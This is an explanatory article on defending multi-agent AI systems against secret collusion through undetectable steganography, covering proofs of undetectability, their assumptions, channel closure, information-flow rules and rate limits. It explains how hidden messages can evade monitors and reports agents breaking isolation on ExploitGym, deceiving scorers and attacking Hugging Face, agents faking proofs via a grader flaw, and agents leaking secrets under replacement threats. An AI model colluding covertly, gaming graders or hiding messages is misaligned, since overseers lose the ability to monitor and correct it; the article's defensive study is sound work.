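# Defences against collusion between AI agents when hidden messages cannot be detected

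## What makes a hidden message undetectable, and what the proofs assume

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, so that an observer does not realise the hidden message exists. Encryption conceals a message's content, but not the fact that the parties are exchanging something secret. Steganography is ancient, and for most of its history it depended on observers not looking closely. Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have described methods for which they can prove, under stated assumptions, that nobody who reads only the text can do better than guess whether it hides anything.

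An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, calling tools and exchanging messages with people or other agents. Operators who worry that their agents might cooperate against instructions usually begin by reading the messages, but they would find nothing if the agents used undetectable steganography. They would then need defences that work without finding the hidden message, such as closing channels, limiting how much can pass, controlling the randomness in outputs, denying the agents shared context, using different models, or inspecting the models' internal states. These defences might work because every proof of undetectability depends on assumptions, and an operator can sometimes make an assumption false.

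### Random choice in generated text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different replies. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the tokens. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. Once the model, the prompt and the temperature are fixed, every possible reply has a definite probability.

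Entropy measures how unpredictable such an output is. If message x has probability P(x), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, a choice among four equally likely options has two, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy matters for steganography because a sender can replace random choices with deliberate ones. Where an honest agent's software picks one of several suitable phrasings at random, a colluding agent can pick the one that means something to its partner. An observer would expect any of these phrasings, so they cannot tell from the text how it was chosen.

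### Two prisoners and a warden

Simmons introduced the standard model of hidden communication in 1983 and published it in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape but can communicate only through letters that the warden reads. He will separate them if he sees any sign of a code, so their letters must look innocent.

The original subliminal channel hid covert bits in the extra digits that prove a message genuine. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* later explained that a channel with r bits of authentication can also carry some smaller number of covert bits. Each covert bit removes one bit of authentication and leaves the open message unchanged. Showing that the covert channel existed could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

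In the AI version, the prisoners are two agents and the warden is a monitor, which can be a person, a program or another AI system. A covertext is an ordinary message with nothing hidden in it, and a stegotext is a message that looks like a covertext but carries a hidden payload. The sender and receiver usually share a key, which is secret random data that the monitor does not have.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) applied this model to language-model agents. It defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and calls it secret when the agents use hidden channels that look like innocent ones. In the paper's account, agents could come to do this without malice. Suppose an agent's objective is the sum of a primary goal, such as the value of a portfolio, and a condition on how it reaches that goal, such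 as committing no fraud. If collusion improves the first term, and the second falls only when a monitor catches the agents, secret collusion scores higher than honest work, and honest work may score higher than open collusion. Training that rewards the total would push agents towards concealment.

### Four greetings

A toy example illustrates most of the theory. Suppose an agent opens each message with one of four greetings, and an honest agent uses each a quarter of the time. The greetings are labelled 00 ("Hello"), 01 ("Hi"), 10 ("Good morning") and 11 ("Greetings"). A colluding sender wants to pass two bits, say 10, to a receiver. The two share a random two-bit key, which they drew beforehand and will use only once. The sender flips each of these bits where the key has a 1, keeps it where the key has a 0, and sends the greeting with the resulting label.

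| Key | Payload 10 after masking | Greeting sent |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | Good morning |
| 01 | 11 | Greetings |
| 10 | 00 | Hello |
| 11 | 01 | Hi |

The receiver reverses the flips and reads 10. The monitor does not know the key, and all four keys are equally likely, so all four greetings are equally likely. The same holds for any other payload. Even if the monitor knows the labels and the masking rule and suspects this payload, the greeting is exactly as likely as it would be from an honest agent. The two-bit payload uses all of the greeting's two bits of entropy, so a third bit could not fit.

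The agents need a new key for each message. If they reuse a key and send the same payload twice, the same greeting appears twice. An honest agent repeats a greeting only a quarter of the time, so a monitor who compares successive messages will notice the repetition.

### Perfect security, and why no test helps

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a work he first presented in 1998, turned the idea into a definition. Write P_C for the distribution of covertext and P_S for the distribution of stegotext. Their relative entropy is

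D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

The relative entropy between the two distributions is never negative, and it equals zero only when they are identical. A scheme is ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. The definition puts no limit on the monitor's computing power and assumes that the monitor knows everything about the system except the key.

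The consequence for detection takes a few lines to derive. Any test amounts to a set R of messages that raise the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability that an honest message falls inside R, which is P_C(R). The miss rate is the probability that a stegotext falls outside R, which is 1 − P_S(R). Adding them gives

false alarms + misses = 1 − [P_S(R) − P_C(R)].

A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of ordinary messages and messages with hidden content. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of messages. The monitor's false-alarm and miss rates therefore add up to at least 1 minus the distance. (Tests that make random choices obey the same bound, because each is an average of tests that don't.) Under perfect security the distance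 is zero, and the sum is exactly 1 for every possible test. For example, a monitor that ignored the text and raised the alarm on a random 5% of messages would have 5% false alarms and 95% misses. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, adopt identical distributions as their condition for this reason, and show that a scheme can meet it without its rate of hidden information falling to zero.

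### How an imperfect scheme gives itself away

Suppose the honest agent instead prefers some greetings to others, using "Hello" 40% of the time, "Hi" 30%, "Good morning" 20% and "Greetings" 10%. The colluding sender still uses the masking rule above, which produces each greeting 25% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.20. The best test on a single message flags "Good morning" and "Greetings", which wrongly flags 30% of honest messages and misses 50% of colluding ones. These error rates add up to 80%, which is better than guessing but far too high to support an accusation.

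An imperfect scheme becomes easier to detect as the sender repeats it. Cachin applies a standard result, Stein's lemma, to the case in which the sender repeats the scheme independently n times. If the false-alarm rate is held fixed, the lowest achievable miss rate shrinks in the long run like 2^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy. In this example D is about 0.154 bits, so each further message eventually cuts the miss rate by about a tenth. A scheme with D a hundredth as large would take roughly a hundred times as many messages to expose, but a monitor could still detect it. In a perfect scheme D is zero, so observing more messages does not help the monitor.

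Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, measured both situations on one task. A small open-weight language model read synthetic incident records and wrote short messages that routed each incident to one of 16 destinations. Each record also held a private bit that was unnecessary for routing. In the imperfect case, the sender disclosed the bit by choosing among its own candidate replies. A public decoder recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was only slightly lower than with the honest sender (98.60% against 98.90%).

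The selection shifted the distribution of messages slightly. Pandey and colleagues score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random guilty case above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A monitor that knew the selection rule reached 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 over 16 messages. Monitors that looked for general oddities in structure, characters or word probabilities stayed between 0.49 and 0.50. A sender designed to preserve the message distribution, using the same samples, still disclosed the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and the informed monitor reached only 0.540 against it. Accumulating messages therefore helps a defender who has a good idea of what to look for, but an unfamiliar scheme may go undetected for a long time even if it is imperfect.

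For hidden messages to be undetectable, the distribution of the whole transcript has to match that of an honest one. Pandey and colleagues give an example with two messages, each of which should be a fair coin toss. The colluding sender makes the first a fair toss and always makes the second equal to it. Each message looks normal on its own, but a monitor who sees both will notice that they always agree, whereas honest messages would agree half the time. An agent that hides data over a long conversation therefore has to imitate how honest messages depend on one another, which is much harder than imitating each message separately.

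### Security against feasible computation

Perfect security requires long keys. In the greeting example, the one-time key is as long as the payload. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proposed a weaker requirement that is enough for most purposes. The stegotext and covertext distributions may differ, provided that no feasible computation can tell them apart.

Undetectability can be defined with a game. The monitor first draws as many honest samples from the channel as it likes. It is then given a black box containing either the hiding scheme or an honest sampler that ignores its input. The monitor feeds the box payloads it chooses, examines the outputs, and guesses which of the two is inside. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it answers "scheme" in the two cases. A scheme is computationally secure if every monitor with a realistic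 amount of time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as the key grows.

Hopper and colleagues prove by reduction that a monitor who could recognise their stegotext could, with the same advantage, distinguish the output of a pseudorandom function (a keyed formula whose values look random) from true randomness. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most cryptography in use depends on them, so a defender should not rely on the assumption being false.

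A short key can now protect many messages, and the sender no longer needs to know the probabilities of honest messages, as long as it can draw samples of them. Hopper and colleagues acknowledge that a real warden might attack the sampling. The proof assumes a perfect source that the sender can rewind and draw from independently, and they call it "the weakest point of all our constructions". A person asked to write the same email from scratch fifty times would not be such a source. A language model comes much closer, because software can return it to the same point in the text and sample again.

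### What the theorems guarantee for generative models

Cachin's definition compares stegotext with an assumed distribution of covertext, so the guarantee is only as good as that assumption. He warned that encrypted text that looks like random bits counts as perfectly secure steganography if honest prisoners are assumed to send each other random bits, which no warden would allow. Nobody knows the true distribution of human prose. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems (2008)* shows that some probabilistic assumptions about the source are unavoidable, and builds perfectly secure systems for sources whose next symbol depends on a bounded number of earlier ones.

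Generative models remove much of the difficulty, because the model supplies the probabilities. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved two theorems that hold for any covertext distribution the parties know. Both theorems rely on couplings. A coupling can be written as a table with the masked payloads down the side and the possible messages along the top. Each cell holds the probability of that payload and that message occurring together. Each row must add up to the probability of its payload, and each column to the honest probability of its message. In the first greeting example, four of the table's sixteen cells hold a quarter and the others hold zero.

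By the first theorem, a hiding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if its probabilities come from such a table. This nearly restates the definition, since the column condition just requires messages to keep their honest frequencies, but it shows that perfect security does not depend on any special kind of text. By the second theorem, the perfectly secure procedures whose messages carry the most information about the payload are exactly those whose table has the lowest entropy. This is because that information equals the entropy of the payloads plus the entropy of the messages minus the entropy of the whole table, and perfect security fixes the first two quantities.

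For a language model, this means that wherever ordinary sampling leaves some entropy, a procedure exists that conveys information in text with exactly the same distribution as ordinary output. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested an implementation on a text model (GPT-2), a speech model and an image model. The estimated divergence between stegotext and covertext was about the size of numerical rounding error, while the divergences for three earlier methods were many orders of magnitude larger. The implementation has practical defects, though the theorems do not depend on them. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding (2026)* reports that the receiver sometimes decodes bits wrongly and that the computation grows heavy with a full-sized vocabulary.

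These results take the covertext to be the model's own output under known settings, so a stegotext that matches GPT-2 perfectly blends in only where GPT-2 output is expected. If the honest agents in a system run with a different prompt or temperature, a message that matches the wrong settings will stand out, like the evenly spread greetings above.

### Five assumptions

The theorems and their surrounding models depend on five conditions, and each gives a defender something to attack.

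(a) The proofs assume that a channel reaches the receiver, but this channel need not be the text that the monitor reads. Hopper and colleagues define a channel as a sequence of time-stamped bits and observe that two people could hide a message in the timing of their emails without changing the contents. AI agents can also use files and tools as channels. Defenders can target this assumption by closing or restricting channels.

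(b) The message has entropy. An agent that can send only one possible message conveys nothing by sending it. Hopper and colleagues require each block of channel output to have a probability below one half, given what came before. Entropy also limits the size of an undetectable payload, and the 2008 construction approaches that limit as messages lengthen. The amount of entropy varies widely between sources. In the experiments of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, uniform noise over 40 symbols had 5.32 bits per token and the speech model had 0.35. Defences that limit how much agents can send, or how freely they can vary it, target this assumption.

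(c) The sender controls how that randomness is used and can imitate honest output. In the greeting example, the sender picks the greeting. If the operator's software picked it instead, the agent could not use it to send a message. To imitate honest output, the sender must be able to match its distribution over the whole transcript. Defences that fix the randomness or supply it from outside target this assumption.

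(d) The parties share a key or can create one. Perfect security requires them to share a secret in advance. Von Ahn and Hopper proved in *Public-Key Steganography* that, under computational security, two parties who have never met can create one over the monitored channel itself. For perfect security, Motwani and colleagues say colluders must share the channel's alphabet, the encoding and decoding rules, and the sampling temperature, as well as a one-time key. Defenders can target this assumption by denying agents shared context, and may weaken it by building a system from different models.

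The sender does not always need a key. With the public decoder of Pandey and colleagues, no key is required, so the monitor can run the decoder too, but it also extracts a bit from every honest message. Without the sender's private record behind a message, the monitor cannot tell whether the bit is a real disclosure or an accident. An operator who removes every shared key therefore may not solve the problem.

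(e) The monitor sees only the message and does not alter it. Motwani and colleagues distinguish monitors that read the channels from monitors that can also read each agent's internal state and simulate the agent, and they allow both kinds to intervene. The proofs that detection is impossible apply only to a monitor that reads messages. Other evidence can still reveal the hidden communication. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, the university's announcement of the 2022 result, gives the example of finding a steganography app on the user's phone. The assumption no longer holds if the monitor uses white-box inspection, which examines a model's internal activations or weights as well as its outputs, or if it alters or replays messages. However, Hopper and colleagues prove that some schemes survive a monitor with limited power to alter messages.

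Breaking an assumption removes the guarantee that hidden messages are undetectable. Agents may still collude using a cruder scheme that a monitor could detect in principle but misses in practice.

### Proofs and deployed agents

A proof that a scheme is undetectable under these assumptions does not show that any deployed agent uses such a scheme, or that an agent could set one up unaided. Motwani and colleagues tested the models of 2024 and found limited ability at perfectly secure steganography, though steganographic skill in general was rising with each generation. Those models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

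More recent experiments show less formal covert signalling. In *Despite Instructions (2026)*, language-model agents with fixed parameters and no prearranged code learned to communicate covertly through repeated interaction. Several pairs passed on a confidential finding although their instructions forbade it and a monitor read every message. This is evidence that agents can develop hidden conventions in the laboratory, but not that their messages were statistically identical to honest ones. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) describe the threats they study, including secret collusion, as "not yet widely observed in practice". This is less reassuring about undetectable collusion, because an operator who only read messages would see no sign of it even if it were happening.

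## Closing or restricting the channels between agents

Every scheme for hiding messages needs some way for the sender's choices to reach the receiver. If nothing the receiver observes depends on the sender, neither a shared key nor a perfect imitation of honest text can get a message through. Closing channels is therefore the strongest defence in principle, but the operator has to find every channel, and the agents have to work without the closed ones.

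### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs another party's program on confidential data. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer has evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

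Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data into a file that the owner can open. Less obviously, the service can lock and unlock a file in a pattern, which a second program can read by repeatedly trying to open the file. The service can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, so that a program running alongside can detect the changes in speed. Lampson sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels (outputs that the owner is supposed to receive) and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

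Lampson's example of a legitimate channel is the bill. The service's owner must get a copy of it, and the service can encode data in the amount. Suppose any charge between £100.00 and £102.55 looks plausible to the customer. That range contains 256 amounts in whole pence, so one bill can carry eight bits. If the customer insists on whole pounds, only three amounts remain, and the bill can carry about 1.6 bits. Lampson estimates that restricting the form of bills in this way leaves "a few bits or tens of bits", and that removing the rest requires a more drastic change.

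A service can't hide a message in its bill if the customer computes the bill. The service's owner publishes a tariff, say £1 for each record processed, and the customer works out the charge from the number of records submitted, so the service chooses nothing on the bill. Lampson compares the arrangement to a purchase order, which the vendor can accept or refuse. The tariff must depend only on things the service can't influence. A charge for computing time would reopen the channel, because the service could work slowly on purpose. The decision to refuse must also come from someone who hasn't seen the data, or the refusal itself would carry one bit of information.

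Lampson generalises this into a principle he calls masking, under which the customer running a confined program determines everything the program sends through its legitimate and covert channels. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce the customer's choices, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk reads until its use of the machine matches what the customer specified.

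Masking works when the customer can calculate the correct bill independently. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) considers a bill produced by a complicated program that the customer can neither run nor check exactly. The customer then has to let the service write the bill and can only judge whether it looks reasonable. Schroeder de Witt argues that operators of AI agents are usually in the same position. An agent learns its behaviour from data, so no complete specification exists to compare its output with, and an operator who could compute the right output independently would have little need for the agent.

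### Rules about where information may go

An operator needs a rule for deciding which channels to close. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns every file, variable and user to a security class, and writes A → B if information in class A may flow into class B. Information flows from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second. If a process combines data from two classes, the result belongs to the lowest class that both may flow into. For example, a report based on medical and financial records may go only to places allowed to hold both.

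The relation has to be transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying a value from A to C by copying it from A to B and then from B to C. Denning also shows that information can flow without being copied. Suppose b starts at 1, and a program sets b to 0 only if a is 0. Afterwards b reveals whether a was 0, even if the program left b unchanged. Similarly, an agent that sends a warning only when it finds something suspicious reveals by staying silent that it found nothing.

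One way to enforce such a policy is to control access. A process may read an object only if information may flow from the object's class to the process's class, and may write to an object only if information may flow from the process's class to the object's. Under this rule, an agent cleared for confidential records cannot write to a public channel, whatever the message contains, so undetectable steganography doesn't help it there. However, Denning's model leaves out covert channels such as system load, which a defender has to deal with separately.

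Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition that covers any output included in the model. They treat a system as a machine that receives commands from users and shows each user some output. Let w be a sequence of commands, and let w′ be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group G. The group does not interfere with user u if, for every possible w,

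output to u after w = output to u after w′.

Under this definition, u sees exactly what it would have seen if the members of G had done nothing. If G consists of the parties with high clearance and u has low clearance, nothing those parties enter can change what u sees. The definition also covers timing, provided the model counts timing as part of the output.

Their machine is deterministic. For agents whose text involves random draws, a natural version of the condition requires the distribution of u's observations to stay the same. This condition can hold for a monitor and fail for the receiver, as in the greeting example, where only someone with the key can see that the payload affects the greeting. An operator therefore can't confirm noninterference from the text alone and has to guarantee it through the system's design.

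### A pipeline of three agents

Suppose a hospital runs three agents. A scheduling agent works from a public timetable, a records agent reads confidential patient files, and a purchasing agent uses public catalogues to order supplies from outside companies. Each agent could send messages to the other two, which makes six one-way links.

| Link | May the receiver know everything the sender knows? | Risk to patient data |
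|---|---|---|
| Scheduling → records | Yes | None |
| Scheduling → purchasing | Yes | None |
| Purchasing → scheduling | Yes | None |
| Purchasing → records | Yes | None |
| Records → scheduling | No | Leak |
| Records → purchasing | No | Leak |

Four of the links pose no risk to patient data, because a hidden message on them could disclose only what the receiver is already allowed to know. The hospital has to close the other two, which run from records to purchasing and from records to scheduling. If it closed only the first, patient data could still reach the suppliers through scheduling.

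But the hospital probably wants the purchasing agent to order what the patients need. If the records agent chooses the quantity of dressings, and anything from 100 to 163 boxes looks reasonable, each order can carry six bits to the supplier. The hospital can apply Lampson's remedy by having an ordinary program count the dressings prescribed in the files and pass the total to purchasing. The supplier still learns the total, which the hospital has decided to disclose, but the records agent can no longer influence it. This remedy wouldn't work if the records agent had to write the supplier a clinical explanation of an unusual request.

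A seemingly harmless link can also carry information backwards. If the scheduling agent keeps the timetable in a file that locks whenever the records agent reads it, the scheduling agent can detect the locks, and the records agent can signal by choosing when to read. Lampson's solution is for the system to give the confined agent, here the records agent, its own copy, so that the scheduling agent cannot detect when it reads.

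The table also covers only the confidentiality of patient data. The scheduling and purchasing agents have no secrets from each other, but they could still conspire to favour one supplier. To prevent that by closing channels, the hospital would have to put each agent in its own class, allow no flow between classes, and shut all six links. Operators who run many agents on separate copies of a task often want this stricter isolation.

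### Pairs, hubs and forms

If all the agents can talk to one another, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links, so ten agents have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. If each agent talks only to a central hub, n agents have only n links. The operator then has fewer connections to secure, and one place to record messages or cut an agent off.

The hub should be an ordinary program. An AI agent there could join the collusion, and it would be linked to every other agent. A simple program can have a complete specification, which makes it a candidate for what Lampson calls a trusted program, one that the customer believes will not leak data or help a confined program do so.

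A hub that forwards free text, however, removes none of the covert channels between the agents. If agent 3 writes a paragraph and the hub delivers it unchanged to agent 7, any hidden payload arrives intact, and all 45 pairs of agents can still communicate. Denning treats permitted flows as transitive, so if one agent may send to the hub and another may receive from it, the first may send to the second. Goguen and Meseguer do not assume that influence is transitive, so their framework can express a policy in which the hub receives everything and releases only part of it. The hub must then select what to release. It could reword each message, which interferes with the sender's control over randomness but leaves the channel open, or it could accept only messages in a fixed format.

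In the incident-routing task of Pandey and colleagues, the sender hid a private bit in its choice of wording. If a hub enforced a fixed format and accepted only the number of the destination, the sender would have no wording to choose. It could still signal with odd and even numbers, but if each incident has one correct destination, it would have to send about half of the incidents to the wrong place, and the operator would soon notice.

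A patient sender could do better by hiding one bit in whether the sum of 100 successive destination numbers is odd or even. Half the time the sum already has the right parity. Otherwise the sender changes one number, so it makes one deliberate error per 200 messages on average. The honest sender in that experiment made about two errors per 200 messages anyway, so an operator might overlook the deliberate ones for a long time. The format has reduced the channel from one bit per message to one bit per hundred messages, but hasn't closed it.

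Fixed formats also don't stop agents from signalling through timing. An agent that always sends the correct number can still send it early or late, or reorder its messages. The hub can prevent this by releasing one message per agent at regular intervals, in a fixed order, with a placeholder when an agent has nothing to send. If the interval is a minute, a task that needs 20 exchanges in sequence takes at least 20 minutes.

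### The isolation that failed in July 2026

These measures work only on channels the operator knows about. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An incident at OpenAI illustrates the danger of missing one.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation of the incident for METR and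 Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

The board was in effect a hub that forwarded free text, and it connected all 719,400 pairs that 1,200 agents can form. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours of the first message. Agents first asked one another for help, often because their tasks were impossible as set, and later organised large projects to deceive the program they believed would score them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, as the agents looked for clues about how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

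According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments whose results would help the others. The researchers could not easily tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and the agents never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for. Still, the channel changed what the agents could do as well as what they knew, and a policy that protects only confidential data would not address the change in their abilities.

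The incident shows that a well-resourced developer could believe it had isolated its agents when it had not, so it is not a case of true isolation failing. Closing the main board would not have been enough, because the agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier and used several other routes. The incident is poor evidence about steganography, because the agents' messages were plain enough for the investigators to sort by topic, and the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

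OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, and the investigators had no access to the main model involved. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so their report does not establish which form of isolation would have worked. OpenAI published its own report on the same day and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, promised tighter safeguards.

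*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on a web-retrieval task. Retrieval mostly requires reading, but agents can use any public site that accepts posts to share notes. An operator who gives agents web access therefore has to restrict what they can write as well as what they can read. Even a page request can carry a message if another agent can see the site's traffic.

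### What agents give away when a channel is open

Operators could leave a channel open and tell agents what not to send. AE Studio, an AI company, tested this in simulated trials after the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* describes how nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. The solution was available in a forum with 24 other agents, but to enter it, each agent had to hand over the token and run a setup script.

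Agents leaked the token in 15% of 181 runs with the swarm, against 2% on ordinary forums. They ran the untrusted script in 24% of the swarm runs and in none of the forum runs. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt before replacement, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents who did not receive that threat. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leakage.

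Both conditions gave the agents a forum, so the trials compare the effects of different participants on it and do not measure the effect of closing the channel. The agents also leaked the token openly, so a filter searching for it could have caught the leaks. An agent willing to leak the token and able to encode it would get past such a filter. The more reliable remedy, which follows from Denning's rule, is to keep the secret from any agent allowed to write to strangers. The operator can store the token in a separate program that uses it on the agent's behalf, so the agent has no token to leak.

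### Whether isolation drives agents underground

Google DeepMind researchers drew almost the opposite lesson from a study of 100 research agents published in September 2026. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a formal language that software can check, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They could use a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating.

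In the first hour the agents proved 37 of the conjectures. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading software and used it to pass fraudulent proofs. These went into the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method, and within half an hour the agents had faked proofs of the remaining 34 conjectures. Nine per cent of the agents cheated without hesitation, and another 5% refused at first and then gave in. But 24% objected, auditing the library, warning others on the bulletin board and in private messages, and filing complaints. The other 62% never noticed the cheating.

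The researchers, quoted in The Indian Express, conclude that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". They recommend giving agents attractive, structured channels that people can audit. If they are right, an operator that isolates its agents may lose the whistleblowers without preventing collusion.

The study supports part of this argument. The same channels carried both the cheat and the objections to it, and this pattern recurred in independent runs. Agents that could not see one another's proofs would have had little to object to. However, every agent in the experiment described by the two press accounts had legitimate channels, so the study did not measure whether a group without them would build hidden channels, or cheat more or less.

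The evidence that agents create back-channels when they lack official ones comes from the incidents at OpenAI. The agents on ExploitGym had no sanctioned way to talk and made their own, but nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with an official message board for comparison. Many of them had impossible tasks and sought help with cheating, which they might also have sought on an official board. To test whether the lack of an official channel leads agents to use unofficial ones, researchers would have to assign identical groups of agents to free discussion, fixed forms or no sanctioned channel, give all three groups access to the same unofficial routes, and count how often each group used them.

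Open channels also helped less than would be expected from the share of whistleblowers, because nobody was monitoring the complaints during the run and the cheats claimed every remaining problem. Isolation would not have stopped the first agent, which found the flaw by itself, but it would have removed the library from which others learned the method. Whistleblowers can only report what they notice, such as a fraudulent proof or an invitation to collude. They are no more likely than any other reader to recognise an undetectable message addressed to someone else.

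An operator can keep some of the benefit of communication without letting the agents talk freely. Denning's policy permits a one-way channel from each agent to the operator, because the operator is allowed to know everything the agents know. Auditing agents could read all the submitted work and report only through that channel. This keeps the agents' complaints useful, provided someone reads them, but loses the warnings that agents passed to each other.

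### The cost in lost cooperation

People run several agents together because they expect them to achieve more than one agent could, and closing any channel takes away some of that gain. The size of the loss is unclear. The DeepMind agents solved 37 conjectures honestly with all their channels open, but there was no matching group of isolated agents to show how many they would have solved without communicating.

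Restricting channels probably hampers some kinds of work more than others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and less well as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. If so, fixed forms and a central hub may do little harm to work that divides into independent pieces with short answers. They would do more harm to open-ended research or negotiation, where an agent may need to explain something that the form's designer did not foresee. If agents became better at cooperating as peers, keeping them apart would also sacrifice more useful work. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects it to be difficult to balance useful cooperation against its dangers.

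Lampson, too, warned that full enforcement might take a lot of resources. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested limiting how much the remaining covert channels can carry, which would take fewer resources.

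## Rate limits, leaked bits and the harm they can do

An operator who can't close a channel can still limit how much it carries. This works without detecting the hidden message, because the limit applies to everything the agent sends. The protection depends on how many bits still get through and what the receiver can do with them.

### The most that an undetectable message can carry

Let M be the payload, K the shared key and X the message that the agent sends. The receiver works out the payload from X and K together. The mutual information I(M; X, K) is the average number of bits that X and K reveal about M. If the agents drew the key independently of the payload, then

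I(M; X, K) = I(M; X | K) ≤ H(X | K) ≤ H(X).

The equality holds because the key alone reveals nothing about the payload. The two inequalities hold because a message can't reveal more bits than its entropy, and knowing the key can't raise that entropy on average. In a perfectly secure scheme, X has the same distribution as an honest message, so H(X) is the entropy of the honest output. An undetectable payload therefore can't exceed that entropy, whatever the code or key length.

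The limit also holds under computational security if the monitor can calculate the probability that an honest agent would send each message. To exceed the limit, the sender would have to send messages that are less probable on average than honest ones, and the monitor could measure the difference.

Suppose an agent writes a report of 300 tokens, and each token has one bit of entropy given the tokens before it. (One bit per token is an assumption, and real text may have more or less.) The report can then carry 300 undetectable bits, which is enough for a 256-bit cryptographic key. Now suppose the agent may only answer yes or no, and an honest agent answers "yes" 90% of the time. The entropy of one verdict is

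H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The agent would need about 640 verdicts to send as much as it could hide in one report.

The entropy that matters here is the monitor's uncertainty about the honest output, and not all of it comes from random sampling. An honest verdict might follow entirely from a file that only the agent has read. A monitor who hasn't seen the file sees "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and a colluding agent can exploit this by lying. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help, because the monitor still couldn't tell which verdict was honest.

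The entropy limit applies only to a sender that wants to stay undetectable. A reckless agent could say "no" half the time and pass a full bit with each verdict. A monitor would soon notice, because in 20 verdicts the agent would say "no" about ten times, compared with about twice for an honest agent. The operator can also rely on a looser limit that covers reckless senders. If a format permits only K different outputs, no sender can pass more than log₂ K bits per output, with or without a key.

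### What an operator can limit

The simplest measure is to shorten messages. At one bit per token, cutting the report from 300 tokens to 30 cuts the largest undetectable payload from 300 bits to 30. The shorter report also leaves out most of the explanation an auditor would want to read.

A fixed format can leak less than log₂ K bits per output when each output has a correct answer. Suppose at most a fraction ε of an agent's outputs are wrong, and the secret is a yes/no fact whose two values are equally likely whatever the correct output is. Pandey and colleagues prove that a receiver can then guess the secret correctly from one output with probability at most 1/2 + ε, even with a shared key. Each output reveals at most 2ε bits about the secret. In their incident-routing task, this limit came to 0.028 bits per message once software had reduced each message to a destination.

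However, small leaks add up. At an error rate of 1.4%, an agent that hides bits by making the sum of destination numbers odd or even could send one bit with certainty about every 36 messages.

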